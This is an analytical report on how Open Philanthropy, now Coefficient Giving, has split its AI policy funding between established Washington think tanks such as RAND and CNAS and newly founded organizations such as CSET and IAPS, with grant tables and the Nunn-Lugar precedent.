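# Funding Established Washington Think Tanks or Founding New AI Governance Organizations

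## The funder, the think tanks and the two ways to pay for AI policy work

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is an American funder and adviser to wealthy donors. It is the largest philanthropic funder of work on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI). Some of its AI money goes to think tanks, research organizations that try to inform or change public policy, many of them in Washington.

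The funder can pay for AI policy work in two obvious ways. It can pay an established institution that already has a reputation, staff and other donors to take up AI, and the RAND Corporation is the best-known case. Or it can help found a new organization that will depend on philanthropy from the start. A hosted centre falls between the two, as a new research group with its own leader and budget inside an older institution. Open Philanthropy used all three approaches before it changed its name.

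### Where the money comes from

Most of the money came from Facebook stock. Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana, and in 2011 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched a foundation, Good Ventures, to give the fortune away. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to GiveWell (2017), it became an independent organization in June 2017.

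Good Ventures has no employees. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, in 2025 the foundation relied on Open Philanthropy's staff for research and recommendations, and the couple paid Open Philanthropy's running costs and funded most of its grants. Tuna chairs Open Philanthropy's board, and Moskovitz sits on it. Grantees therefore deal with professional grantmakers, but the two people who supply most of the money also oversee the organization that advises them on spending it.

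The new name went with an effort to bring in other donors. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Alexander Berger (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than $200 million of it from donors other than Good Ventures. Roughly four-fifths therefore still came from the couple behind Good Ventures. Grantees in AI safety have few alternatives of the same size. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a regularly updated donor table, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety giving at $400 million in 2025, against $60 million for Longview Philanthropy, another adviser to donors. Coefficient Giving has conceded that it holds "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money, according to *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer. Transformer disclosed in the same article that Coefficient Giving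 is its primary funder.

The funder's ties to effective altruism also matter in Washington. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and many of Open Philanthropy's early employees were sympathetic to it. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, writes that this link put the funder years ahead on AI safety but also made it a target for people in the industry who think the fears are overblown. Berger told Smith that the label "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point", though he still defends the movement's goal. Any grantee takes on some of the association, and an institution with an older name and other donors can presumably offset it more easily.

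### What a think tank does, and who pays it

Think tanks cannot make policy, so their staff try to influence the people who can. They publish reports, brief officials and congressional aides on the findings, and testify when congressional committees invite them. Some also run exercises such as war games. In ChinaTalk's 2023 interview *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*, Jason Matheny, then a year into running RAND, recalled asking the strategist Andrew Marshall which of RAND's methods had mattered most. Marshall chose war games over game theory and deterrence theory because the games made decision-makers notice that their assumptions were unrealistic.

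Think tanks lend people too. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a federal agency can borrow an employee from a university or a qualifying non-profit for up to two years at a time. Many more analysts resign, join an administration and come back afterwards. Matheny, for example, directed the intelligence agencies' research arm, founded a centre at Georgetown University, led technology policy in the Biden White House and then took over RAND.

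Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), its first long explanation of its AI policy grants, opens with an example from the end of the Cold War. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and colleagues at Harvard wrote a report on what might happen to the Soviet arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar shortly before publication, and after the meeting Carter stayed to draft a bill with three of the senators' aides. The resulting programme, usually called Nunn-Lugar, had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013.

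The story is attractive to a funder, and Open Philanthropy offered it only as proof that work on governing a technology can do great good. Carter later wrote that the senators and their aides were already working on a similar scheme when he arrived to brief them, which makes the credit harder to assign. Nobody can say how much of the law would have existed without the report, and nearly every claim that a think tank changed a policy has the same problem.

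RAND had nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in annual revenue at the time of the interview. Most of its income comes from research contracts, mainly with government agencies. Matheny said of these sponsors, "they own the question. We own the results." He estimated that RAND persuades a sponsor to accept a better question about a third of the time. Its less restricted money came from foundations and a few open-ended government projects. Think tanks that do less contract research raise money from foundations, companies, individuals and governments, including foreign ones. A philanthropist who funds a subject that no agency has yet asked about can therefore have influence well out of proportion to the sum.

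### The institutions

Four of the institutions in this comparison were already established when they took the funder's AI money. RAND began after the Second World War as a research project for the US Air Force and now studies health and education as well as defence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), founded by Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell in 2007, is a much smaller defence and foreign policy think tank. Its staff have often moved into senior government posts. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), founded in 1962, works on similar subjects on a larger scale. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb started the Federation of American Scientists in 1945 to warn the public and advise the government about nuclear weapons. It now works on science and technology policy generally.

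The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is the hosted centre. Matheny founded it at Georgetown in 2019 with Open Philanthropy's backing, and it studies AI and other technologies as matters of national security.

Of the new organizations, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is the most clearly focused on AI. It works on standards, international agreements and "compute governance", meaning policy for the chips and data centres that AI requires. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), included here as a comparison from outside Washington, advises the British government on extreme risks, including those from AI and biology. The Institute for Progress, founded in 2022, works on AI among other subjects, including high-skilled immigration and how governments fund science. Open Philanthropy was an early supporter.

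### Four arrangements for paying

The form of a payment settles who decides what the money buys, and so how firm a hold the funder keeps on the work.

General support is a grant that the recipient may spend on anything within its mission. In 2025, IAPS received a general support grant of about $11.5 million over two years from Open Philanthropy, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, a third-party copy of the funder's grant records. The funder gives up any say over which paper comes next but decides whether to renew the grant. That decision gives it only mild power over a group with a dozen donors, but may be the most important fact about the finances of a group with one large donor. General support is also legally convenient because US tax law forbids a private foundation to earmark a grant for lobbying, but lets it support a public charity that does some lobbying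 of its own. The funder has a separate arm, the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, that can legally pay for lobbying directly.

A project grant pays for a stated piece of work or for a named researcher's time. Open Philanthropy's 2020 list has two grants labeled "CNAS, for Scharre" and one labeled "RAND, for Lohn". Paul Scharre writes about autonomous weapons and military AI, and Andrew Lohn about how far AI systems can be trusted to behave as intended. With a project grant, the funder chooses the subject and often the person, while the institution provides its name and keeps control of the conclusions. The weakness is key-person risk, the chance that a grant loses its value because one person leaves. Scharre stayed at CNAS, but Lohn later moved from RAND to CSET.

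With a discretionary gift, the institution's president decides how to allocate the money. Open Philanthropy supported RAND this way under Matheny. Such a gift is formally less restrictive than a project grant because the funder names no topic, but it depends on the funder's judgement of one leader and so carries key-person risk. It also gives the president a fund that no government sponsor controls.

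Any of these grants can go through fiscal sponsorship, a legal arrangement in which an existing charity receives the money and handles payroll, contracts and tax filings for a project that is not yet a charity itself. IAPS is sponsored this way by Rethink Priorities, a research charity in California. According to IAPS's *Governance*, it answers to Rethink Priorities' board and is supported by its operations department. IAPS takes no money from for-profit organizations, citing intellectual independence. Sponsorship spares a young group months of paperwork, but it also puts the sponsor's board between the funder and the people doing the work, and that board could in principle overrule the project's director.

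### What the funder wants

In its 2020 statement, Open Philanthropy said it wanted to raise the odds of good outcomes from transformative AI, above all by reducing the risk of catastrophe. It defined transformative AI as software that affects the world's trajectory at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Such software need not match people at everything. Open Philanthropy gave the example of a few narrow systems that automate parts of nuclear command in the United States and Russia and accidentally cause a war, which it hoped was very unlikely.

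The funder acknowledged that few people in AI policy shared its focus, and that this was understandable because the questions are speculative and lie beyond most planning horizons. It would still fund work on nearer-term problems if it thought the work had a decent chance of helping later, "regardless of whether a given grantee has any interest in transformative AI". Grants to a defence think tank would be hard to justify otherwise. Under this policy, the funder needs only to believe that a sound paper on, say, the testing of military software serves both its own purpose and the author's.

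The harder problem was knowing which policies to ask for. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might hand the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might bring growth and calmer politics, or leave too little time to prepare. Open Philanthropy calls this uncertainty about whether reaching a policy goal would help or harm "sign uncertainty". It illustrated the effect with an example. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If the grant also has a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 20 units and each unit costs $50,000, even though success is still twice as likely as harm.

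A funder that reasons this way will hesitate to pay for campaigns. In 2020 the funder preferred to support research into which goals were worth having, advice and training for governments, and the recruitment of capable people to the field. It backed advocacy only for the few goals it had come to trust, such as better methods for assuring that advanced AI systems are safe. The same reasoning applies to the choice of grantee. An established institution with its own convictions may use a grant to press for something the funder later regrets. A group that the funder helped to create is more likely to share the funder's doubts, but also its mistakes.

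### Who decides now

Luke Muehlhauser ran the US AI policy grants until July 2026, when Caleb Watney took them over. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Watney also runs government relations and a fund for economic growth and scientific progress. Muehlhauser's team, renamed AI Governance & International Policy, may still make some US grants, but the funder hopes Watney will eventually be responsible for all of them. Watney worked at three older policy institutions before co-founding the Institute for Progress, so he has experience with both established and new organizations.

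He joined an organization that was trying to move quickly. Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) that transformative AI might arrive within the next few years. A typical grant in her portfolio now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. She also wrote that part of her staff's job is to help create missing organizations.

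### Four grounds for comparison

Credibility is the first consideration in most arguments about the two routes. It covers whether officials and their aides believe a grantee and whether they will meet its staff at all. A long-established name presumably helps, though it may help less on a subject where the institution has no record.

Independence means the grantee is free to reach conclusions the funder dislikes. Outsiders also have to believe the grantee is free, and a think tank with a single donor will struggle to convince them, even if its work is honest.

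A grantee that shares the funder's aims tends to be less independent, but it needs little supervision and will keep working on transformative AI when another topic becomes fashionable. Without shared aims, a grantee may produce excellent work on a different topic.

Speed here means how soon a grant produces useful work. A new group must hire before it can publish, and an old one must fit a new subject into its procedures. The delay can be decisive because political openings are short. Nunn recalled that he and Lugar built a consensus among senators within three to four weeks of Carter's briefing in November 1991. A think tank still recruiting its first analysts that month would have had no work to show the senators.

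## Where the money went, 2015 to 2026

Published grant records show that Open Philanthropy gave about $188 million for AI policy to think tanks and similar groups. Half of it went to CSET, the centre hosted at Georgetown. Established institutions received about $43 million and new organizations about $45 million, a difference too small to mean much given the gaps in the records.

The amounts come from Open Philanthropy's grant pages and from Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, which covers 2,289 grants across all the foundation's causes. The latest think tank grants with confirmed amounts are from June 2025.

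### Small grants and one very large one, 2015 to 2020

Open Philanthropy's 2020 post came with a list of the 37 grants it had made since 2015 at least partly for their effect on AI governance. The list gives a rough guess at the share of each grant that paid for governance work, but no dollar amount. The guess is over 90 per cent for 22 grants and under 35 per cent for 11. The lower group includes grants to the career advice charity 80,000 Hours and to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. The other four fall in between, including a 2017 grant to OpenAI that also supported technical safety work.

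Before 2019, much of the policy money supported individual scholars. The economist Robin Hanson had a grant at George Mason University, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe had one at Yale and another at Oxford. Established think tanks received only three grants in those years. Two went to CNAS for the work of Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, and one went to the Wilson Center, a policy forum in Washington.

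In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years for CSET. That was about 465 times the $118,307 it granted CSIS the following year to explore possible projects on AI accidents and technological competition.

Small grants to established think tanks became more common after CSET opened. Six of the 17 grants listed for 2020 went to them, two each to CNAS and the Wilson Center and one each to RAND and CSIS. One grant to the Wilson Center provided $291,214 to pilot an AI policy training programme, according to Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program*. The World Economic Forum received up to $50,000 for a workshop, according to Longterm Wiki's *World Economic Forum — Global AI Council Workshop*.

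The dates don't fit a plan of cheap trials at old institutions followed by a large commitment to a new centre. Open Philanthropy also said its annual spending on AI governance fluctuated greatly with available staff time and the opportunities it happened to find. The jump from two listed grants in 2019 to 17 in 2020 may reflect little more than those fluctuations.

### The grants by class

The tables below include a grant only if the funder or Good Ventures published the amount. They cover think tanks and policy groups, and leave out individual scholars, technical laboratories and most university research. A dash means the date is unconfirmed or the term is unstated.

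The established group also includes the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Foundation for American Innovation (a right-leaning technology policy group), the Institute for Security and Technology, and the Tony Blair Institute in London. The 2020 date for the CNAS grant is inferred from the two grants for Paul Scharre on the funder's list for that year.

| Established institution | Date | Amount | Term | Type | Record |
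|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| RAND | Apr 2023 | $5,500,000 | – | Discretionary gift | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | Oct 2023 | $10,500,000 | – | Discretionary gift | Good Ventures |
| RAND | Apr 2024 | $2,500,000 | – | Discretionary gift | Good Ventures |
| RAND | Aug 2024 | $6,000,000 | – | Discretionary gift | Good Ventures |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2,500,000 | – | Discretionary gift | Good Ventures |
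| CNAS, for Scharre | 2020 | $116,744 | – | Project grant | Good Ventures |
| CNAS | Jul 2022 | $5,149,398 | 3 years | Project grant | Good Ventures |
| CNAS | Jun 2025 | $8,324,325 | 3 years | Project grant | Good Ventures |
| CSIS | Sep 2020 | $118,307 | – | Project grant (planning) | Good Ventures |
| Carnegie Endowment | Apr 2025 | $443,732 | 2 years | Project grant | Good Ventures |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Jun 2023 | $552,500 | – | Project grant | Open Philanthropy |
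| Foundation for American Innovation | Jul 2024 | $423,500 | – | Exit grant | Good Ventures |
| Tony Blair Institute | – | $636,000 | 2 years | Project grant | Open Philanthropy |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Early 2025 | $240,597 | – | Project grant | Open Philanthropy |
| Total | | $43,005,103 | | | |

RAND and CNAS together account for 94 per cent of this total. The other five institutions shared about $2.4 million.

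The second of the hosted group's two members is the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where the grant paid for a new programme of technical research on governing AI.

| Hosted centre | Date | Amount | Term | Type | Record |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| CSET | Jan 2019 | $55,000,000 | 5 years | Founding grant | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | Aug 2021 | $38,920,000 | 3 years | General support | Good Ventures |
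| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Early 2025 | $5,423,018 | 4 years | Project grant | Open Philanthropy |
| Total | | $99,343,018 | | | |

Among the new organizations, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) received slightly more than IAPS, but in many smaller grants. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance is a think tank, and SeedAI is a small American AI policy non-profit. The Center for Responsible Innovation combines AI policy research with public education. Global Shield and Good Ancestors Policy press governments to prepare for global catastrophes.

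| New organization | Date | Amount | Term | Type | Record |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Jan 2024 | $3,011,895 | – | General support | Good Ventures |
| IAPS | Apr 2024 | $828,049 | – | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| IAPS | Apr 2025 | $11,510,081 | 2 years | General support | Good Ventures |
| GovAI, ten grants | 2020 to Feb 2025 | $12,994,152 | – | Mostly general support | Open Philanthropy |
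| GovAI | Jun 2025 | $2,800,000 | – | General support | Good Ventures |
| CLTR | Aug 2024 | $5,119,246 | 3 years | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Responsible Innovation | – | $3,000,000 | 2 years | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Global Shield | Early 2025 | $2,320,000 | – | Project grant | Open Philanthropy |
| SeedAI | Early 2025 | $1,610,178 | – | General support | Open Philanthropy |
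| Simon Institute | – | $1,461,194 | 2 years | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Good Ancestors Policy | Early 2025 | $580,236 | – | Project grant | Open Philanthropy |
| Total | | $45,235,031 | | | |

The totals exclude six further payments that are less certain. RAND appears to have received another $5 million in July 2024, and $10 million over three years for Canary, a project to evaluate AI models. The others are $8 million to CSET in January 2021, $597,717 to Carnegie in March 2022, $24,350 to CNAS in 2020, and $291,214 to the Wilson Center. Including all six would raise the total for established institutions to about $59 million and the total for hosted centres to about $107 million, while the total for new organizations would stay at $45 million.

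The CSET figure at least has some outside support. CSET announced that a $42 million increase from Open Philanthropy, its main funder, had brought its total funds for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. The three grants total $101.9 million, including the uncertain $8 million.

### From CSET to RAND to the new groups

Grants to established institutions grew much larger after 2020. CNAS had earlier received a sum that might cover part of one researcher's time, and then received $5.1 million over three years. Its renewal in June 2025 was worth about $2.8 million a year. Gifts to RAND began in April 2023, after Matheny had become its president, and reached $16 million by October.

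New AI policy groups received little funding in this period. GovAI received about $6.1 million in grants before 2024, compared with $21.9 million for established institutions. The Institute for Progress received more, but the money came from a separate budget for innovation policy.

From January 2024 to June 2025, the balance shifted toward new organizations, which received about $30.2 million in grants with firm dates, compared with about $20.2 million for established ones. The uncertain RAND money could reverse that order if all of it belongs to these 18 months, but new groups also received about $9 million in grants without a firm date, most of which probably belongs there too. The April 2025 award to IAPS was larger than the $11.3 million that RAND, CNAS and Carnegie together received from April to June that year.

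IAPS's award comes to about $5.8 million a year, twice the yearly rate of the CNAS renewal. CSET's first grant provided $11 million a year, and the August 2021 addition provided about $13 million a year more.

The kinds of grant differed as sharply as the amounts. About 87 per cent of the money for new organizations was general support. The funder labelled none of the table's grants to established institutions as general support. They were project grants, gifts to RAND for Matheny to allocate, and one exit grant. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a compilation of foundation tax filings, does list Good Ventures' payments to RAND as general support, but the funder still tied most of its money for established institutions to a subject or to one leader's judgement.

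Project grants can be narrow, and they are easy to end. Carnegie's grant supports research on international AI governance led by one scholar, Matt Sheehan, and came through an open call for proposals, according to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)*. The Foundation for American Innovation received $552,500 in June 2023 and, 13 months later, a smaller exit grant to support its operations as the funding stopped.

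Open Philanthropy gave CLTR £4 million over three years and, unusually, offered to match up to £3 million raised from other donors. The table counts only the £4 million. A matching offer encourages a young organization to find other donors, which helps its independence as well as its budget. The grant falls under both AI and biosecurity, so part of the money supports work on pandemics.

### Gaps in the records

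As of November 2025, the newest awards in Good Ventures' database were from June, so any count made before the end of the year could miss grants from the second half. Published amounts can also change after they first appear. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* listed the 2022 grant as $4,816,710, and Good Ventures later raised the figure by about $333,000. Neither entry explains the revision.

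Some grants never become public. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counted 226 public AI safety grants for 2025 and described the total of non-public grants as unknown. Confidential grants may be more common in policy than in laboratory research, since a think tank can have political reasons to keep a donor's name private, but the records don't show whether they are.

The published entries can be incomplete. According to RAND's tax data on Grantable, Good Ventures paid RAND about $26.7 million in 2023, while the two AI gifts published for that year total $16 million. The other $10.7 million may have nothing to do with AI, since Good Ventures funds many causes and RAND studies many subjects.

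Money also reaches policy researchers through third parties. Open Philanthropy gave $35,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports other groups' research, for activities at the Oxford Martin initiative. A search for Oxford among the recipients would miss this grant. Larger sums could pass the same way through fellowship programmes and regranting funds, and a count by recipient would credit them to the intermediaries.

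Other donors also contributed. CSET also thanked the Hewlett Foundation, a university technology network and Georgetown itself for supporting it. According to Open Philanthropy's call for AI governance proposals, more than 20 other philanthropists had asked to hear about AI grant opportunities it recommended, though each gave far less than Open Philanthropy did.

The Federation of American Scientists has no row in the tables because its best-documented AI grant came from a funder other than Open Philanthropy. Its *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) announced an 18-month award from the Future of Life Institute for work on AI and nuclear weapons, biology, autonomous weapons and cyber security. The Future of Life Institute had received four grants from Open Philanthropy between 2015 and 2018, but that is no reason to count the 2024 award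 as Open Philanthropy's money.

Some recipients are hard to classify as established or new. GovAI began at Yale in 2016 and later worked inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so its first grants went to something close to a hosted centre. It is now independent and has a decade of experience, and GovAI (2026) announced a permanent Washington office in November. It appears as new in every table because it was founded for AI policy.

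The Institute for Progress is new by any definition, but the funder supported it for innovation policy. Its first grant, in October 2021, was $2,215,000 over 18 months. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress — General Support (2023)* describes three more grants worth $9,341,660 over three years. Good Ventures lists $7.8 million for the same support, perhaps because it counts only its own share. Both descriptions mention immigration and the organization of science, but not AI. Including all these grants would raise the total for new organizations to about $57 million.

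Epoch AI affects the totals more. It publishes data and forecasts on AI progress that policymakers use, but it isn't a think tank in the usual sense. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving announced a three-year, $68 million renewal of its funding for Epoch, recommended partly by Muehlhauser. Counting that grant as policy money would raise the total for new organizations to about $113 million, above the total for the hosted centres.

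### Beside the whole AI safety budget

Policy grants to think tanks are a small part of what Coefficient Giving now spends on AI. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, nearly twice the combined total of the three tables.

The funder describes those totals as covering "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". That description does not mention policy, so the totals may exclude some or all of the think tank grants. The dated grants in the tables come to about $21 million for 2024 and $29 million for the first half of 2025, but their share of the annual totals would be hard to interpret. The *Bulletin*'s estimate of $400 million for 2025 is a somewhat better comparison because it draws on all the public grants of two of the funder's programmes. The confirmed think tank grants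 from January to June 2025 were about 7 per cent of that full-year estimate.

Technical research received a much larger share. Berger reported that technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Training also received funding. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, was awarded $25.6 million in June 2025, three times the CNAS award that month.

The grants named in Coefficient Giving's September 2026 announcement continue this trend. Resolution, a new organization for research on aligning AI with human intentions, received $160 million, the funder's largest AI safety grant. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, received more than $70 million over two years. The announcement names no new grants to RAND, CNAS, CSET or IAPS.

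Policy spending probably grew too, but it is unclear by how much. Coefficient Giving closed its open call for AI governance proposals in January 2026. According to a copy of the notice on Granted AI, a grants search service, the funder expected its governance giving to keep growing that year but wanted its staff to spend more time looking for gaps themselves. GovAI plans to expand its American policy research team from five people to dozens but has not said who will pay for it.

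## The case for funding established institutions

An established institution can start on a new subject with staff, connections and a reputation that a new organization would have to build or do without. Its senior fellows have often served in government, and some hold security clearances that let them discuss classified programmes with the officials who run them. Its staff know which congressional aides handle which bills. It already employs editors and press officers, and officials can cite its work without explaining what the institution is.

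The Nunn-Lugar programme, the funder's favourite example of successful policy philanthropy, depended on old institutions from start to finish. The host institutions and the foundations played different roles in it.

### How the Nunn-Lugar law came about

The foundations had paid for research on nuclear danger for years before they needed it. One was the Carnegie Corporation of New York, which is separate from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank Andrew Carnegie also founded. The corporation dates its programme on avoiding nuclear war to 1983, the year after David Hamburg became its president (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2012). The MacArthur Foundation made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, between 1984 and 1989. The last was worth $5 million over five years, according to *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a case study on Open Philanthropy's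 website (Soskis, 2013).

By 1991 the hosts therefore had people who knew the subject. Brookings held the grants for the task force on proliferation, and its researchers had been developing an approach called cooperative security, in which the two superpowers would help each other secure and reduce their weapons. At Stanford, William Perry led a group studying the Soviet arms industry. Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs had Ash Carter's team. *Soviet Nuclear Fission* (Carter, Miller and colleagues, 1991) examined how Soviet control of nuclear weapons might fail if the country broke up. Kurt Campbell, one of its four authors, later co-founded CNAS.

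Senator Sam Nunn already knew that the security of nuclear weapons was a problem. He told a White House forum in 1995 that his worry began in 1975, when a guard at an American nuclear site in Germany handed him a note asking to talk in private. Nunn heard that some of the men guarding the weapons were on drugs. In August 1991, days after the failed Soviet coup, he met Mikhail Gorbachev, who gave evasive answers about who had controlled the Soviet arsenal during the coup. That autumn Nunn and Representative Les Aspin added a provision to the annual defence bill that combined humanitarian aid with help securing the Soviet weapons, but they withdrew it because of strong opposition.

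On 19 November, six days after the withdrawal, Hamburg brought Carter, Perry and John Steinbruner of Brookings to meet Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar. Carter presented the Harvard study, and drafting began the same day. On 21 November he repeated the briefing at a breakfast for 16 senators, and several opponents of the earlier proposal changed sides. The Senate approved the new version 86 to 8 before the end of the month, and President Bush signed it on 12 December. The following March, the Carnegie Corporation paid for the senators to visit Russia and Ukraine with Hamburg, Carter and Perry. Congress then widened the programme.

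Much of the failed provision's content survived in the law that passed, so the two can be roughly compared. But the study wasn't the only thing that had changed. Lugar brought Republican support, the new proposal concentrated on weapons, and Soviet officials had just come to Washington to ask for help. Soskis thinks Nunn might have passed something similar without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. The Soviet Union was weeks from dissolution, so a delay could have left weapons unsecured.

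In a dissertation on the law that Soskis quotes, a former member of the Harvard staff gave the hosts and the senators roughly equal credit. Congress might have had nothing to put in its bill without the study, and the scholars could never have turned their ideas into law themselves. The two sides might not have met "without a platform of established prior relationships".

Many of those relationships came from the Carnegie Corporation, which had invited the senators and the scholars to the same meetings for years, and Hamburg made the introduction himself. This makes the precedent a weaker argument for the value of an institution's own contacts, because a new organization can also have a well-connected funder. But a new organization could not have had a finished study in November 1991 by people who had worked on Soviet weapons for years. The host institutions most involved in the drafting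 were university centres, so the precedent favours established experts more clearly than it favours Washington think tanks.

### Small grants before a large one

A funder can try out an established institution cheaply because its researchers are already on the payroll. Open Philanthropy tried out CNAS this way for five years before it funded a large programme there.

Its first grant, in August 2017, supported outreach by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. Danzig had already drafted a manuscript on the risks of advanced technology. The $260,000 let him revise and publish it, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Open Philanthropy said it broadly shared his concerns, particularly about accidents with increasingly complicated technology, and thought his experience made him a good person to raise them with the national security community.

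The manuscript became *Technology Roulette*, a report on how the military and intelligence agencies should manage the risk of losing control of their own technology. In September 2018 Open Philanthropy renewed the grant with $400,352 so that Danzig could share the report's ideas with more American officials and with security leaders abroad. Open Philanthropy classified both grants under global catastrophic risks, a broader category than AI.

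In 2020, Open Philanthropy gave CNAS a $24,350 planning grant to explore possible projects on AI governance. A further $116,744 that October supported Paul Scharre's work on AI and security. The next year, the funder provided $101,187 over 18 months for a working group of technical and policy experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe. According to Open Philanthropy, the group was to look for confidence-building measures for military AI, which are steps that make states less likely to enter a conflict through miscalculation.

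Open Philanthropy made the three-year grant of more than $5 million in July 2022, after spending about $900,000 on five smaller ones. Its grant pages don't present the smaller grants as stages in a plan, and the "planning" grant came third, so the funder may have taken opportunities as they arose. Either way, it had seen what two CNAS researchers produced and how the institution handled its money before making a large commitment.

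Suppose a funder thinks a $5.1 million programme has an even chance of being useful. Funding such programmes immediately would cost an average of $10.2 million for each useful one. If the funder first spends $900,000 on trials that reliably identify the bad ones, the average cost falls to $3.45 million per attempt, or $6.9 million for each useful programme. The trials save money only if the funder's initial confidence is below about 82 per cent. No real trial is that reliable, but the calculation also ignores the work that the trials at CNAS produced.

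Funders can also support new organizations in stages, and GovAI's funding arrived in many modest grants. But $24,350 would not pay even one analyst at a new organization for long, whereas at CNAS it could fund a few months of work by people who already have salaries and other duties. Staged funding is slow, though, and a funder that expects transformative AI within a few years can't spend five years on trial grants.

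### What CNAS did with the large grant

CNAS (2022) announced a project on "AI safety and stability" that August, with staff from five of its research programmes. They would study how to prevent catastrophic AI failures, how the Defense Department could ensure its AI systems were safe, and what governments could do by controlling computing hardware. An established host can offer expertise it already has. CNAS had specialists in China, military operations and trade controls working in the same building, and the grant gave them a reason to work on AI.

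By October 2026, the web page for CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* project listed 34 items, including reports on AI and nuclear stability, biological weapons, the balance between cyber attack and defence, chip smuggling and the testing of military systems. The count is generous because it also includes opinion articles and a Netflix documentary in which CNAS staff appear.

Evidence that the work changed policy is much harder to find. The closest candidate is the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 that would require location verification for advanced AI chips so that authorities can detect smuggling to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes several possible methods, from inspections and company declarations to signals from the chips. CNAS published *Secure, Governable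 Chips*, a paper on building controls into AI hardware, in January 2024 and a paper on smuggling later.

The bill isn't law yet, but it has done well so far. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, an announcement from the office of its sponsor, Rep. Bill Huizenga. In November 2026, senators were considering it and two other chip security bills for the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

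An opponent of the bill drew the clearest connection to CNAS. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that Congress might later require remote "kill switches" in chips, and cited the January 2024 reports from CNAS and RAND as signs of support for the idea. Those reports proposed more than the bill does. RAND's proposal included licences limiting how much processing a chip could do before its owner had to renew them. According to the critic, CNAS also wanted users to report processing data to manufacturers.

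The bill's supporters describe its origin differently. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House Panel Passes Chip Security Act to Curb Semiconductor Smuggling*, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party presented it as a response to its own report on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The opening clauses of U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) argue that better detection of smuggling could let the government relax export controls for friendly countries.

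CNAS may well have helped to make controls on AI chips a normal subject in Washington. Its link to this bill is weak, however, and RAND published a similar proposal in the same month, so CNAS can't be given sole credit. The report's influence on Nunn-Lugar is far better documented. The record includes a dated briefing, the names of the people who wrote the draft, and a senator's public description of the report's effect on him as "astounding".

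### The grants that stayed small

CSIS is larger than CNAS and at least as well known, but its planning grant led to nothing comparable. Open Philanthropy made that grant in 2020 to explore possible projects on the risk of AI accidents while countries compete over technology, and no published grant to CSIS for AI followed. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), which was part of the consortium behind the cooperative security work of 1991 under a slightly different name, also received a grant for this purpose. Open Philanthropy gave CISAC $67,000, and later $365,361 to study hypothetical scenarios involving AI and strategic stability, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation*.

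Open Philanthropy gave no public reason. It may not have liked the projects CSIS came up with, or CSIS may have preferred another donor's projects. If the funder did decide against CSIS, it had spent only about 2 per cent of what it later paid CNAS for three years, which is how staging should work. The difference between the two is still hard to explain if an institution's reputation is the main thing a grant buys. CNAS's success seems more likely to have come from having Danzig and Scharre, who were already writing about the dangers of AI and related technology, than from its name.

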